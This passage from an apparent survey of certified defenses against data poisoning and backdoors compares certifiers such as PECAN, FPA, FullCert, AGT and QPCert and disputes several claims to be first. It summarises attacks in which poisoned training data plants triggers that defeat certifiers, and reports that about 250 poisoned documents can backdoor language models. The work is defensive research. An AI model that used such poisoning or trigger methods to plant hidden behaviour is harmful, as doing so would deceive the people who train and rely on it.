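A deployed system that relies on certificates needs a fallback for inputs it cannot certify, such as asking a person, using a simpler method or refusing to answer. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can force a system into this fallback. They trained networks to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input, when the evasion certifier can no longer prove the prediction robust. One version of the attack requires control of training, which a supplier of finished models would have. The other only requires adding malicious examples to the training data.

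With 1% poisoned data, certified robustness fell by up to 95 percentage points. All of the certificates were still true, but the attack overloaded whatever came after the certifier, and adapted versions of existing backdoor defenses had little or no effect. Certified accuracy measured on clean test data before deployment also does not predict certified accuracy on the inputs an attacker will send, because the clean data lacks the trigger.

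These experiments used certifiers that cover only test inputs, but a joint certificate does not rule out the attack either. It proves that the prediction stays the same, but does not guarantee that the certifier will still succeed on the attacked data. A prediction that is robust at twice the allowed limits is still robust at the allowed limits after an attack, so an exact method would still certify it, while a loose one might not.

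Changing one part of PECAN's training data can reduce the certified lead by at most two votes, so a prediction certified for 9 changed parts is still certified for at least 5 after the attacker has changed 4. The effect of a trigger is harder to bound because PECAN certifies the region around the input it receives. If the attacker has already moved that input by ε′, the region reaches up to 2ε′ from the original. FPA has no separate certifier that could fail, and altering r features, in training or at test time, lowers a simple vote's certificate by at most r.

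This protection often does not extend to the poisoning rate in the 2021 attack. That rate, 1%, is 500 images on CIFAR-10, and an ensemble of 100 models cannot certify more than 50 insertions.

### Who was first

Several papers claim to be first, and most of these claims hold only with a qualifier. PECAN and FPA both provided deterministic joint certificates in 2023, but only for ensembles built for the purpose. Lorenz and colleagues call FullCert the first deterministic certifier against both attacks, which holds if the claim is limited to single networks trained in the ordinary way.

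Lorenz and colleagues describe FullCert as the first work to bring bound-based certification to training. AGT appeared in the same year, 2024. In the extended AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues describe FullCert and MIBP-Cert as more recent work with similar methods and a narrower scope. The two groups seem to have developed the idea at nearly the same time.

Gosch and colleagues call QPCert the first white-box poisoning certificate for neural networks, meaning one that uses the model's internal structure. This claim also overlaps with AGT and FullCert. In their overview of certificates, QPCert is the only entry marked as both deterministic and valid for joint changes, but they present the overview as a selection, and it leaves out PECAN and FPA. Their claim to the first certificates for graph networks against poisoned node features is narrower and easier to defend.

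In their 2026 paper on the exact program, Sosnin and colleagues accurately claim the first sound and complete method for standard, unmodified training. The abstract's claim to the first exact certification of training-time robustness is too broad. Sabanayagam and colleagues had already computed exact certificates against flipped labels for infinitely wide networks, as Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper.

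### How far this is from deployed models

The largest network with joint certificates in the table is ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, and its certificates are probabilistic. The smallest language model in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues had 600 million parameters. Deterministic methods have so far handled only much smaller models. The exact program has been applied only to linear models, and FullCert only to networks of about three layers.

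Work from 2026 has mostly covered a wider range of attacks rather than larger models. The most recent, Rose and Oprea's framework from October, adds new combinations of limits, but its experiments still use MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rose and Oprea list the need to train thousands of models as a limitation and hope that later methods can replace some of that training with formulas.

Souly and colleagues found in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, regardless of model size. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the poisoned share being small, but a fixed number is easier for certifiers to handle than a fixed percentage. AGT's bounds tighten when the same number of poisoned examples is in a larger batch. A voting ensemble doesn't need more models as the corpus grows, so each model trains on more text.

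A vote would need at least 500 models to withstand 250 inserted documents, and there is still far too little text to train that many. The shares that Souly and colleagues report imply that the largest models saw about 22 times as much text as the smallest. Split among 500 models, the largest corpus would give each one about 4% of the text the smallest model trained on. Giving each one as much as the smallest model had would take about 23 times the largest corpus, and the vote would then be among 600-million-parameter models.

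The test-time half of the guarantee is missing too. The methods in the table certify a class or a number, while a language model produces a long sequence of words. Its trigger is also an inserted phrase rather than a small shift in each feature, so PECAN would need an evasion certifier that handles such insertions and works on every model in the ensemble. Where the victim's own request contains the trigger, as in the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues, a poisoning-only vote would be enough. The obstacle there is the quality of 500 models trained on so little text.
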